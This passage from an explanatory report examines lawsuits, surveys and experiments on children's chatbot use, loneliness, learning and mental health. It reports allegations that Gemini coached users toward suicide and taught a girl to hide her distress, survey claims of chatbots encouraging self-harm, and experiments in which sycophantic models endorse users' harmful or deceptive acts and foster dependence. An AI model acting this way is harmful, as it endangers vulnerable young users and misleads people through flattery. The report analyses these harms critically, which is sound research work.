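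A lawsuit over Google's Gemini may provide an earlier test. Joel Gavalas sued in San Jose in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, 36. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reported his allegation that two months with Gemini turned Jonathan from an ordinary user who wanted help with his writing into someone scouting a possible violent mission. Google appears to have made its argument about dynamic outputs in this case. If the judge accepts that argument, the Raines' product claims would become harder to defend, but their negligence claim would not depend on it.

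In a newer suit, filed on 4 November 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini, which she used on a Chromebook from her school, diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. According to the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), she brings the usual claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and adds one under California's companion chatbot law. Suing under a statute can save a plaintiff from having to argue that a duty exists. Google may well dispute that a chatbot inside its search engine is a companion chatbot. The law took effect in 2026, too late to apply to the cases of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer.

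Settlements have left the law unclear because they end cases before courts decide the issues. Garcia's case was the furthest along of the chatbot death cases, and it could have produced an appeals court ruling on free speech or a jury finding on causation. Instead, it settled, and Conway's order remains one trial judge's reading of untested allegations. When a company fears that its riskiest case will set a bad precedent, both the company and the grieving family have good reason to settle.

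### What the social media cases add

The lawsuits over social media addiction rest on the same theory and have reached juries. Thousands of plaintiffs allege that platforms such as Instagram and YouTube harmed children's mental health through features designed to keep them watching. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes Garcia as applying the reasoning of those cases to a chatbot. Under that reasoning, a court looks at what a feature does, even if the defendant objects that software is a service.

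In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in the first of California's test trials, over harm to a young woman's mental health. Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The verdict shows that a jury can accept a link between a product's design and psychological injury, but it does not bind other juries. When the plaintiffs' side tried to combine the next two test cases, Meta's lawyer called them "fundamentally different" from each other, as Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported.

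Judges have also let related claims go forward:

- In February 2026 a federal judge in Oakland rejected the platforms' attempt to end a suit by a rural Kentucky school district. More than 1,000 other districts have filed similar claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).
- Later that month a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok under Section 230, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported.
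- A federal judge mostly refused to decide the states' case against Meta without a trial, and scheduled an advisory jury for August, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled with the states that month.

Bernard and Hendrix note that many allegations in October's state suits against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just settled. The comparison helps chatbot plaintiffs most on Section 230, because OpenAI cannot blame other users' posts for what ChatGPT wrote. It helps them less on free speech, because the Raines can hardly explain their son's death without quoting the conversations, whereas a lawyer suing Instagram can attack endless scrolling without mentioning any particular post. The Raines also have to prove what caused a death, which the Los Angeles plaintiff, who survived, did not have to do.

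## How many children use chatbots, and do chatbots affect their social development?

The CHATBOT Act's sponsors were right that most American teenagers use chatbots. About two in three do, and more than a quarter use them every day. It is much less clear whether chatbots damage children's friendships, because most surveys of minors are one-time surveys and most of the relevant experiments involved adults.

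### Most teenagers use chatbots

The most reliable figures on teenagers come from the Pew Research Center. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The polling firm Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, and it provides internet access to members who lack it. Sixty-four per cent of the teens said they used chatbots, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the true figure is very probably a majority.

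Pew found that 28 per cent of teenagers used chatbots daily, according to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reported that more than half of those daily users talked to a chatbot several times a day or more. In February 2026, 24 per cent of US adults used chatbots daily and 51 per cent did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Teenagers are more likely than adults to use chatbots, but only slightly more likely to use them every day.

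More teenagers have used chatbots for practical tasks or fun than for conversation or emotional support. In a Pew survey, 57 per cent said they had used one to search for information, 54 per cent to get help with schoolwork and 47 per cent for fun. Sixteen per cent had used one for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Black teens were the most likely to have sought emotional support or advice, at 21 per cent, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or white teens.

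Cruz's complaint that parents are "in the dark" also has some support. Only 51 per cent of the parents thought their teen used chatbots, and 28 per cent were not sure. About four in ten had never discussed chatbots with their teen. Fifty-eight per cent were against their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

### Children under 13

The sponsors also claimed that a large percentage of younger children use chatbots. Pew's youngest respondents were 13, but Common Sense Media, the nonprofit whose polling Robbie Torney cited to the Senate, has since run two national surveys that include children as young as 9.

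Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026. The research firm that ran the survey invited the children through parents on its own panel, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026). Two-thirds of the children had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, including 58 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 and 77 per cent of those aged 16 and 17.

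In the same report, a larger share of the children, 86 per cent, used "any type of AI", but that includes the AI summaries at the top of search results, so the figure is not a measure of chatbot use.

The later survey found lower use among younger children. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published on 27 October, Common Sense Media reported on 1,211 children of the same ages. Just under half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, with use at 36 per cent at age 9, 55 per cent at 11 and 73 per cent at 13. Much of the difference is probably because the October report was about media use in children's free time, whereas the March survey counted any use, and 47 per cent of the younger AI users in March had used AI on a school device.

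Either figure supports the sponsors' claim and means that millions of children use products whose makers set a minimum age of 13. Neither survey covers children younger than 9.

Children can use chatbots without being attached to them. In the October survey, only 15 per cent of the younger users and 11 per cent of the teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Four per cent of the children named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 66 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 named YouTube.

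### Why estimates of "companion" use vary so much

Torney told senators that three in four teens had used AI companions. A few months later, Pew found that 16 per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation. Both surveys covered the same age group, so the gap comes mainly from the different questions they asked.

Torney's figure came from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teens in April and May 2025. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios reported that this could include ChatGPT and Claude if teens used them that way, but Futurism described it as excluding general-use chatbots like ChatGPT.

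The confusion comes from the wording shown to the teens, which Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, later reproduced in a presentation. Teens read that they could use companions to chat about their day, talk through feelings, create a digital companion or role-play with fictional characters. They also read that the survey was not about homework helpers, image generators or voice assistants "that just answer questions". The definition excluded certain uses without clearly excluding any general-purpose chatbot. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes.

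On that definition, 72 per cent of teens had tried a companion, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month and 13 per cent used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. A third of teens used companions for social interaction and relationships, while 46 per cent regarded them as a tool or program, according to Nightingale's *One third of American teens use AI chatbots for 'social interaction'*. Nine per cent used one as a friend or best friend and 8 per cent for romance.

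Other surveys have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US teens, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teens, 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* | Americans, 13–24 | Use AI characters in an intimate, companion-like way | 15% |
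| Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* | People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| CSBA | US teens, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |

The JED Foundation, a mental health group, used an even broader category in a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). That category would include a 15-year-old NPR interviewed, who kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades.

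The narrower figures are more relevant to claims about chatbots as substitute friends. They suggest that roughly one in ten to one in six American teenagers use chatbots in a personal way. That is still many teenagers, but far fewer than the "three in four" that senators heard.

### Do chatbots replace friends?

Schatz applied his claim about chatbots replacing real relationships only to some children. Nine months earlier, in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the organization's chief executive, James Steyer, had spoken of a whole generation replacing human connection.

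His organisation's own survey gives little support for that. Eighty per cent of the teens who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the AI, according to CSBA. But 31 per cent found talking to the AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and a third had discussed something serious with it instead of with a person. Those answers are consistent with AI replacing some human contact, but a teenager can take one problem to a chatbot and still have plenty of friends.

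When a child talks to a chatbot a lot and sees little of other people, there are at least two possible explanations. The chatbot may have displaced friends by taking up time or by making human company seem like harder work. Or the child may already have been lonely and turned to the chatbot because nobody else was available. Both may be happening, in different children, and many others may use chatbots with no change to their social lives.

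Surveys have linked heavy use to loneliness. In the March 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Children who found it hard to make friends were also more likely to discuss their feelings with AI (48 per cent, compared with 31 per cent of other children). This pattern could arise because AI use replaces time with other people, or because lonely children turn to AI for company. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a single survey cannot establish which came first, or whether something else caused both.

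The largest of these surveys, in which Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, has the same limitation. Gault reports that about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship and a third had used AI as a companion, so most of those users must have had a close friend. People who used AI for company were lonelier, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it that way. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the AI supplemented human relationships or replaced them. They also found that young people with none of the kinds of friendship they studied often lacked a trusted adult outside the family, a problem with no obvious connection to chatbots.

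The most useful survey for understanding substitution comes from the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection. The group surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 and sorted them by how they used AI. The 74 reports that 28 per cent rarely or never used it, 39 per cent used it mainly as a practical tool, 18 per cent used it for personal support, and 15 per cent had companion-like relationships with AI characters.

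Among those who used AI for personal support, the researchers found two groups that a count of friends would not distinguish, because both reported having many. One group used AI as one of several ways to work through their feelings, while the other used it in place of people because they felt unable to take their problems to anyone.

The Rithm researchers also found that loneliness and the number of friends barely predicted dependence on AI. Feeling like a burden to others predicted it much better, as did feeling unable to be oneself or having no one to turn to. One 24-year-old, for example, went back to AI after noticing that people had tired of hearing the same complaint. These results suggest that being lonely or having few friends is a poor indicator of who is at risk. They are consistent with the link between loneliness and frequent use, because a child can use AI daily for homework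 without depending on it emotionally.

That evidence supports a weaker version of Schatz's claim, that some young people tell a chatbot things they would otherwise have told a person. It does not establish that the chatbot caused the distance between them. In the cases the Rithm Project describes, the trouble often began earlier, with a quarrel or a humiliation. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI also disagree about whether his troubles or his chatbot use came first.

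### What follow-up studies can add

Researchers need to question the same children more than once to tell these explanations apart. If chatbots displace friends, children who use chatbots more at the start should later lose more friendships than equally sociable children who use them less. If loneliness comes first, lonelier children should be more likely to take up chatbots later.

*AI Technology Panic* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured dependence on AI and mental health problems at two points in time among 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose average age was 13. Adolescents with more problems at the start were more likely to become dependent on AI, but dependence at the start did not predict more problems later. This favours the view that troubled children turn to AI. However, the study did not measure friendship, and two measurements cannot rule out harm that takes years to develop.

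Newer results may be less reassuring. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children in poor mental health may seek out AI, and that using it may then make their mental health worse. Her team has a forthcoming study of middle-school pupils.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. The closest is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week study of 981 adults by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation, despite the random assignment. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Researchers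 could fix both problems by asking some teenage users to cut down for a few months and comparing their friendships with those of users who carried on as usual. The National Science Foundation could fund such a trial under the bill.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist who testified to the Senate, was concerned that chatbots that always agree could affect children's relationships even without reducing the time children spend on them. Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas, described the attraction in WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*: "When you're talking to AI, you are always right." Nair became uneasy after a friend had a chatbot write the message ending a two-year relationship.

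Experiments support part of Prinstein's argument. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or harming someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and saw a reply that either flattered or challenged them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about a quarter more in the right than the other group did, and were about a tenth less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and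 were keener to use it again.

The researchers chose at random who got flattery, so the flattery very probably caused the difference. A drop of a tenth after one conversation is modest, but a teenager who takes every argument to a chatbot might experience it many times. The researchers measured what people said they intended to do, and did not check whether they later made up with the other person.

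Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more. A company could build a chatbot that gives users some practice in disagreement, but it might lose users.

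All the participants in both sets of experiments were adults, so the results can't show whether flattery affects teenagers more or less. Prinstein's point about teenagers' sensitivity to social feedback is a good reason to suspect that it affects them more. But teenagers who argue with classmates all day may be harder to sway than adults answering questions online.

### Do chatbots weaken memory?

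The most likely source for the Senate Commerce Committee's claim about memory recall is an MIT Media Lab study that was widely covered in the press in 2025. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from Boston-area universities to write short essays while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a line from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

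The difference may arise because people who let ChatGPT write a sentence never had to compose it, so they had little reason to remember it. The researchers did not test whether using ChatGPT weakens memory in general. The gap also narrowed in later sessions, once people knew to expect the question.

In a fourth session, which came closer to testing a lasting effect, the researchers asked participants who had previously used ChatGPT to write without it. Seven of the nine could not quote their essay correctly, compared with one of the nine who had switched from writing without ChatGPT to using it. Only 18 people took part in that session. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reporting of results. Kosmyna's team had called the findings preliminary and asked journalists not to write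 that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

In a later and more direct test of memory, *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 university students to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored about 58 per cent and the others about 69 per cent. This is better evidence that people retain less of what they study with a chatbot, though the experiment covered only one topic and these students were also adults.

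The best evidence on minors concerns mathematics. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with a standard version of GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students who had no AI, but did 17 per cent worse than them on the exam, when GPT-4 was taken away. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam results about the same as with no AI.

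The committee's claim is therefore too general. The evidence better supports the claim that students learn less when a chatbot does the work for them, and that the harm depends heavily on how the chatbot responds. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70 per cent of teens use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those use it in ways that leave critical thinking to the AI. Family accounts would let parents see this, but a time limit alone would not stop a chatbot from giving a student the answer within a minute.

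### Can children tell a machine from a friend?

The committee's other developmental claim, about children's ability to tell human relationships from non-human ones, probably draws on research into how children think about robots and voice assistants. Much of that research predates ChatGPT.

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments, *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012). Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. An adult then interrupted a game and put the robot in a closet while it objected that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark. Afterwards, most of the children said the robot was intelligent, had feelings and could be their friend. Fewer thought it deserved freedom or the right to vote. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, but more than half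 still treated it as having a mind and some moral standing.

Children make finer distinctions about household devices. Flanagan and colleagues (*The Minds of Machines*, 2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The children generally thought neither would feel a pinch. They thought Alexa could think and could be upset if someone was mean to it, but credited the Roomba with much less. Alexa's ability to talk seems to explain the difference, and current chatbots talk far better than Alexa did then.

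Many children today are also unsure what AI is. In the March 2026 survey, 40 per cent believed that "AI is responsible for the things it says" and only 32 per cent knew that it is not. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." Eleven per cent of AI users, and 22 per cent of those who had a hard time making friends, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

These findings show that children readily attribute feelings to talking machines, younger children more than older ones. But the committee claimed that chatbots may weaken an ability children already have, and the robot and Alexa studies cannot test that because the children were questioned only once. Familiarity could just as plausibly make children more sceptical, as it may have done with television.

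Family accounts under the CHATBOT Act would clearly disclose that the chatbot is AI and not a person, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. But the children in Kahn's experiment already knew they were talking to a robot, and most still thought it had feelings. This suggests that a label could correct a child who believes a human is typing, but would do less for one who knows the chatbot is a machine and thinks it cares.

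### The American Psychological Association's advice

In June 2025, the American Psychological Association published a health advisory called *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*. It covers people aged roughly 10 to 25 and warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy or intent of what a chatbot tells them.

The association wants companies to build products for adolescents differently from products for adults, with protective default settings and less persuasive design. It does not recommend keeping teenagers off chatbots. It suggests that AI that simulates a relationship should regularly remind users that they are talking to a machine and encourage them to seek human contact, especially when a young person is in distress. It also wants schools to teach how AI works and where it goes wrong. Much of this, particularly the protective defaults, is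 compatible with the CHATBOT Act, but the bill relies mainly on parents, while the advisory puts more of the responsibility on companies.

The advice is sensible, though it draws heavily on what psychologists know about adolescence and social media. There was little direct evidence on chatbots when the association wrote it. The advisory is therefore valuable as expert judgement, but it is not further proof that chatbots damage friendships.

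### Evidence of benefits

The association also encourages uses of AI that help adolescents learn, and some evidence supports these uses. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance. Students with a place in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of that gain must come from additional teaching time.

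Younger children can benefit from much simpler conversational programs. Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged 3 to 6 listen to a story, some of them with a program that asked questions and responded to their answers. The program discussed only the story, so the conversation could not become a friendship. Children who used it understood the story better than those who only listened, and about as well as those who were asked the same questions by a human partner.

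Evidence of social benefits is weaker. In the March 2026 survey, 40 per cent of young AI users had practised conversations or social skills with AI, as had 47 per cent of those who found it hard to make friends. In the 2025 survey, about two in five companion users said they had then used such skills in real life, according to CSBA. These are the users' own impressions, and nobody checked whether the real conversations went better. A shy teenager might well gain confidence from rehearsing a difficult conversation, but Cheng's results give a reason for doubt, since a chatbot that keeps agreeing is poor preparation for talking to a friend who might disagree.

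Most children still prefer to talk to people about their feelings. In the March survey, 56 per cent said they would turn first to a trusted adult, 32 per cent to a friend and 5 per cent to a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 per cent chose a chatbot.

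## Do chatbots harm young people's mental health?

Chatbots harm a young person's mental health if they leave it worse than it would have been without them. So far, the evidence that distress leads young people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots cause distress. Trials of everyday chatbot use have found small effects on loneliness and little or no effect on general mood. But the participants were adults, and the trials were too small to detect a severe harm that affects only a few users.

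Researchers can't observe the same teenager over the same year both with and without a chatbot, so they compare groups. No trial appears to have randomly assigned half of a large group of teenagers to give up chatbots for months. Even such a trial would probably record too few suicides to compare, because suicide is rare. Researchers instead measure loneliness, mood and symptoms, but reassuring results on those would not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death.

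A lawsuit cannot settle the question either, because a family could prove that a chatbot helped cause one death even if chatbots benefited most teenagers. Lawsuits also do not reliably show how common such harm is.

### Why heavy users can look worse even if chatbots do nothing

Many studies find more distress among heavy chatbot users than among light users, but this difference is weak evidence of harm.

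Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are depressed, and that chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. Half of the depressed teenagers use a chatbot heavily because they want someone to talk to at night, while only one in ten of the others do.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 720 | 12% |

The heavy users are more than four times as likely to be depressed, although the chatbot has not affected their mental health. Depression led to their chatbot use, which is called reverse causation. A survey taken on a single day cannot distinguish this from the chatbot causing depression.

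Following the same teenagers for a year gives better evidence. Of the 800 who were well at the start, 80 were heavy users and 720 were not. If 10 per cent of each group became depressed during the year, heavy use made no visible difference. If 20 per cent of the heavy users did, compared with 10 per cent of the others, that is a warning sign but not proof, because trouble at home might have led those teenagers to use the chatbot heavily and later made them depressed.

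### How many young people ask chatbots for help

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) provided the first nationally representative US figures. A team led by RAND, a research institute, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1 per cent had asked an AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous.

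By November 2025, 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 in the US, or about eight million, had sought mental health advice from chatbots, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). That total includes many adults. Among the 1,009 respondents, before weighting, about one in ten of those aged 12 to 14 had sought such advice, as had nearly one in five of those aged 15 to 17.

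Part of the increase probably came from a change in the questions, which in November also mentioned feeling stressed. Regular use hardly changed, and nearly all the growth was among people who ask for advice less than once a month. In the first survey, 65.5 per cent of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, or 8.6 per cent of all respondents. In the second, it was 42.8 per cent of a larger group, or 8.2 per cent of all respondents.

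More than nine in ten users in both surveys called the advice helpful, although only a quarter in the November survey called it "very helpful". The researchers warn that these ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than good advice. They did not ask whether users felt better a week later or check what the chatbots had written.

In the November survey, 63.3 per cent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. This is the finding that best supports Cruz's complaint that parents are uninformed. But many of these young people were also getting help elsewhere. Those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot.

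Research in England also suggests that chatbots mostly supplement other help. In *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, Sandle (2026) reports that nearly 3 per cent of the adolescents surveyed there had used one for mental-health support, and that use was markedly higher among vulnerable and marginalised groups. In the United States, The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) puts the figure at 12 per cent among young people who report mental-health struggles, and their reactions were mixed.

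Surprisingly, the survey of struggling young people produced a lower figure than RAND's survey of young people in general. The wording probably explains much of the difference. "Mental health support" sounds like treatment, whereas advice when angry or stressed could include a question about a quarrel with a friend.

### Studies that follow people over time

The most relevant follow-up study is still the one of Chinese adolescents, in which distress predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later distress. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed that study with the rest of the research on adolescents in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. They note that the two motives linking distress to dependence were escaping bad feelings and seeking company. Across the studies they reviewed, symptoms came before heavy or dependent use more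 consistently than after it.

That is reassuring, but it comes mostly from one study of one country, published in 2024, and the adolescents studied used earlier systems than American teenagers use now. "Dependence" is also hard to measure. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that those more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant feelings, which was in turn associated with less anxiety. The researchers suggest that their scale may partly have identified students who were busy using AI for coursework.

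Research on adults gives more support to the idea that chatbots do harm. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more emotionally isolated. But that result depends on a single survey question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

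*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their later well-being, with an estimate close to zero (−0.03 standard deviations).

The researchers did find a small indirect link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, when heavy users reported lower well-being, mainly because they also spent less time with other people in person. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who was already unhappy may have withdrawn from friends and turned to Character.AI.

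Dropout weakens the study further. Sixty-three per cent of the original participants did not return, and the heaviest users were less likely than others to come back. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but adjustment cannot replace the missing data on how those people fared. The researchers also recruited nobody under 18, so the study gives no direct evidence about users of Sewell Setzer's age.

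### What one-time surveys add

Most research on minors consists of one-time surveys. The most alarming one in Nagata's review covered 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

If those figures are roughly right, the bill's sponsors were correct that some chatbots have encouraged self-harm. But the figures may not be reliable estimates of how often this happens. They are nearly as high as the share of young people who told RAND they had ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Some respondents may have counted role-play or a clumsy reply as encouragement, and nobody can check without the conversations. The survey also doesn't show what the adolescents did afterwards.

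Other surveys suggest that why people use chatbots matters more than how much they use them. Nagata and colleagues describe research on young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. Among Chinese college students, depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not with using it to learn. These patterns could arise because unhappy people have more reason to seek comfort from chatbots, or because using chatbots for companionship harms people.

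Something else may cause both the distress and the chatbot use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a 2026 survey of adolescents, found that those who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A child with a frightening parent has good reason to be anxious and to prefer a companion that never shouts. A researcher who did not ask about abuse might blame the chatbot for the anxiety.

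The correlations are often moderate. Among medical students, *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* reports a correlation of 0.32 between dependence on AI and depression, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That would make dependence reasonable for a doctor to ask about, but it doesn't show whether treating the dependence would relieve the depression.

### Trials of ordinary chatbots

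A randomised trial avoids reverse causation because researchers assign what each participant does, regardless of mood. But participants in the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial chose how much to use ChatGPT, so reverse causation could still explain why the heaviest users ended up lonelier.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different conversation topics and to text or voice versions of ChatGPT. Neither the topic nor the choice of text or voice had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The trial therefore gives little support to the common claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely, but it doesn't refute the claim either, because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

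Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed that gap in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. This group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

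The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the block ended, at 0.16 standard deviations. But giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or wider psychological well-being at either point. The trial provides good evidence that everyday use can make some adults slightly lonelier, but none that it makes them depressed.

Even the small effect is open to doubt. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have made a point of seeing friends. About 26 per cent of the one-day group failed to finish, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. Stopping helped the heaviest daily users no more than lighter users, which is surprising if chatbots cause loneliness by taking up time. People who had held their accounts longest benefited most.

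Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered the inner workings of an AI model to create five versions, with personalities ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 adults had only one conversation.

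At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, they grew sadder about ending their conversations, more so with the warmer versions. The researchers compare this to habits in which people want something more while enjoying it less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health.

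This is the strongest experimental support for Schiff's concern about emotional dependency, because participants were randomly assigned to the warm chatbot. But the effect was modest, at about six points on the measure of sadness, and attachment is not an illness. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, which people also liked best, so a company could increase attachment just by building what its customers prefer.

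Other trials have found short-term relief from loneliness or no effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games that the comparison group had played proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

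These findings may not apply to children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on human-like chatbots, warns that findings in adults do not automatically carry over to adolescents, who may be more sensitive to such systems. Teenagers also live differently from adults. They see classmates and teachers all day whether or not ChatGPT is available, which might protect them from the loneliness in Zhao's trial. But a teenager who asks ChatGPT for homework help instead of a parent may lose one of the few regular conversations the two have.

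### Chatbots designed for therapy

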